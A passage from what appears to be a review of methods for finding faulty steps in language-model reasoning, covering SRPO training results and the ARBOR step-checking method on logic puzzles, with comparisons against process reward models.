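| Olympiad mathematics | 26.0 | 25.0 ± 1.5 | 25.7 ± 0.9 | 25.5 ± 1.2 |
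| StrategyQA | 71.4 | 69.5 ± 2.8 | 69.6 ± 3.9 | 74.9 ± 0.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 65.8 | 66.1 ± 16.7 | 77.7 ± 2.3 | 80.6 ± 0.9 |
| Physics | 26.6 | 26.9 ± 6.8 | 39.8 ± 13.0 | 45.5 ± 11.8 |

No method improved results on the kind of problem used for training. The large gains are on general knowledge and science questions, and random restarts achieve most of the gain in CommonsenseQA and physics. If SRPO worked by correcting faulty steps in olympiad solutions, it should have produced at least some gain on olympiad problems. The training may instead have changed something more general, such as how reliably the model finishes a response in the required format. Variation between runs could also account for the difference in physics between the two kinds of restart.

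### Puzzles in which a program can check each step

Researchers use rollouts and diagnoses when they have no exact check on intermediate steps. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by choosing tasks with fixed rules: ZebraLogic puzzles, where the solver uses a list of clues to match people to houses and other attributes; the 24 Game, where the solver combines four numbers to make 24; and PlanBench, where the solver must produce a valid sequence of actions.

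A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, first translates each reasoning step into an operation, such as deriving a fact, assuming a hypothesis, checking a result or rejecting a branch. The translation was at least 89% accurate on every task tested. Ordinary code then adds each operation to a tree of everything established so far and checks whether a derived fact follows, whether a correct solution is still reachable, and whether a final answer is valid.

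"Reachable" has a stricter meaning here than in the rollout studies. In the 24 Game, a solution is reachable if the numbers left are 3 and 8, because 3 × 8 = 24, but not if they are 5 and 8. Reachability in this sense doesn't depend on which model continues, and it has no sampling error. But it doesn't measure how likely a particular model is to find the solution or to back out of a dead end.

The researchers applied the method to responses from Qwen3-8B and asked four annotators to review the flagged steps. For unsupported deductions, the category closest to an invalid step, the results were:

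| Method | Flagged steps confirmed | Confirmed failures found |
|---|---|---|
| ARBOR | 78% | 80% |
| Process reward model (Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B) | 9% | 9% |
| Low token confidence | 11% | 11% |

The comparison favours ARBOR, which has the rules of each puzzle, while the PRM was built for mathematics and had to flag a fixed share of the text. The PRM had the best *ProcessBench* score among the PRMs compared earlier, but its result here is still a reason to be cautious about using it outside mathematics. ARBOR was less reliable at detecting underthinking, which means abandoning a line of reasoning that could still succeed. Annotators confirmed only 32% of its underthinking flags, compared with 27% for a method that looks for words such as "alternatively".

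Li and colleagues then examined which failures were associated with wrong answers, comparing responses of the same length on the same task. Responses containing a derivation that didn't follow from their established facts had 2.9 times the odds of ending incorrectly. The odds were 1.7 times as high for responses containing a check that reached the wrong result. They were 10.1 times as high, the largest increase, for responses that committed to an answer contradicting the established facts or the task, but that failure is nearly the same as giving a wrong answer.

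Abandoning a workable branch changed the odds by a factor of only 1.07, because the model usually returned to it or found another route. But in the median case, the model used 21% of its tokens elsewhere before coming back. Someone trying to make the model faster would want to find these detours, but most of them are irrelevant to locating the step that caused a wrong answer.

These odds are only associations, because the researchers didn't remove a faulty step and rerun the model. A response with an unsupported deduction may have failed because the puzzle was hard and led to several mistakes at once. To apply the method to a new kind of problem, someone must also define the problem's facts, its permitted operations and a test of whether a solution is still reachable. This is practical for a logic puzzle but much harder for an olympiad problem, where deciding whether a partial argument can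 still succeed may be as hard as solving the problem.
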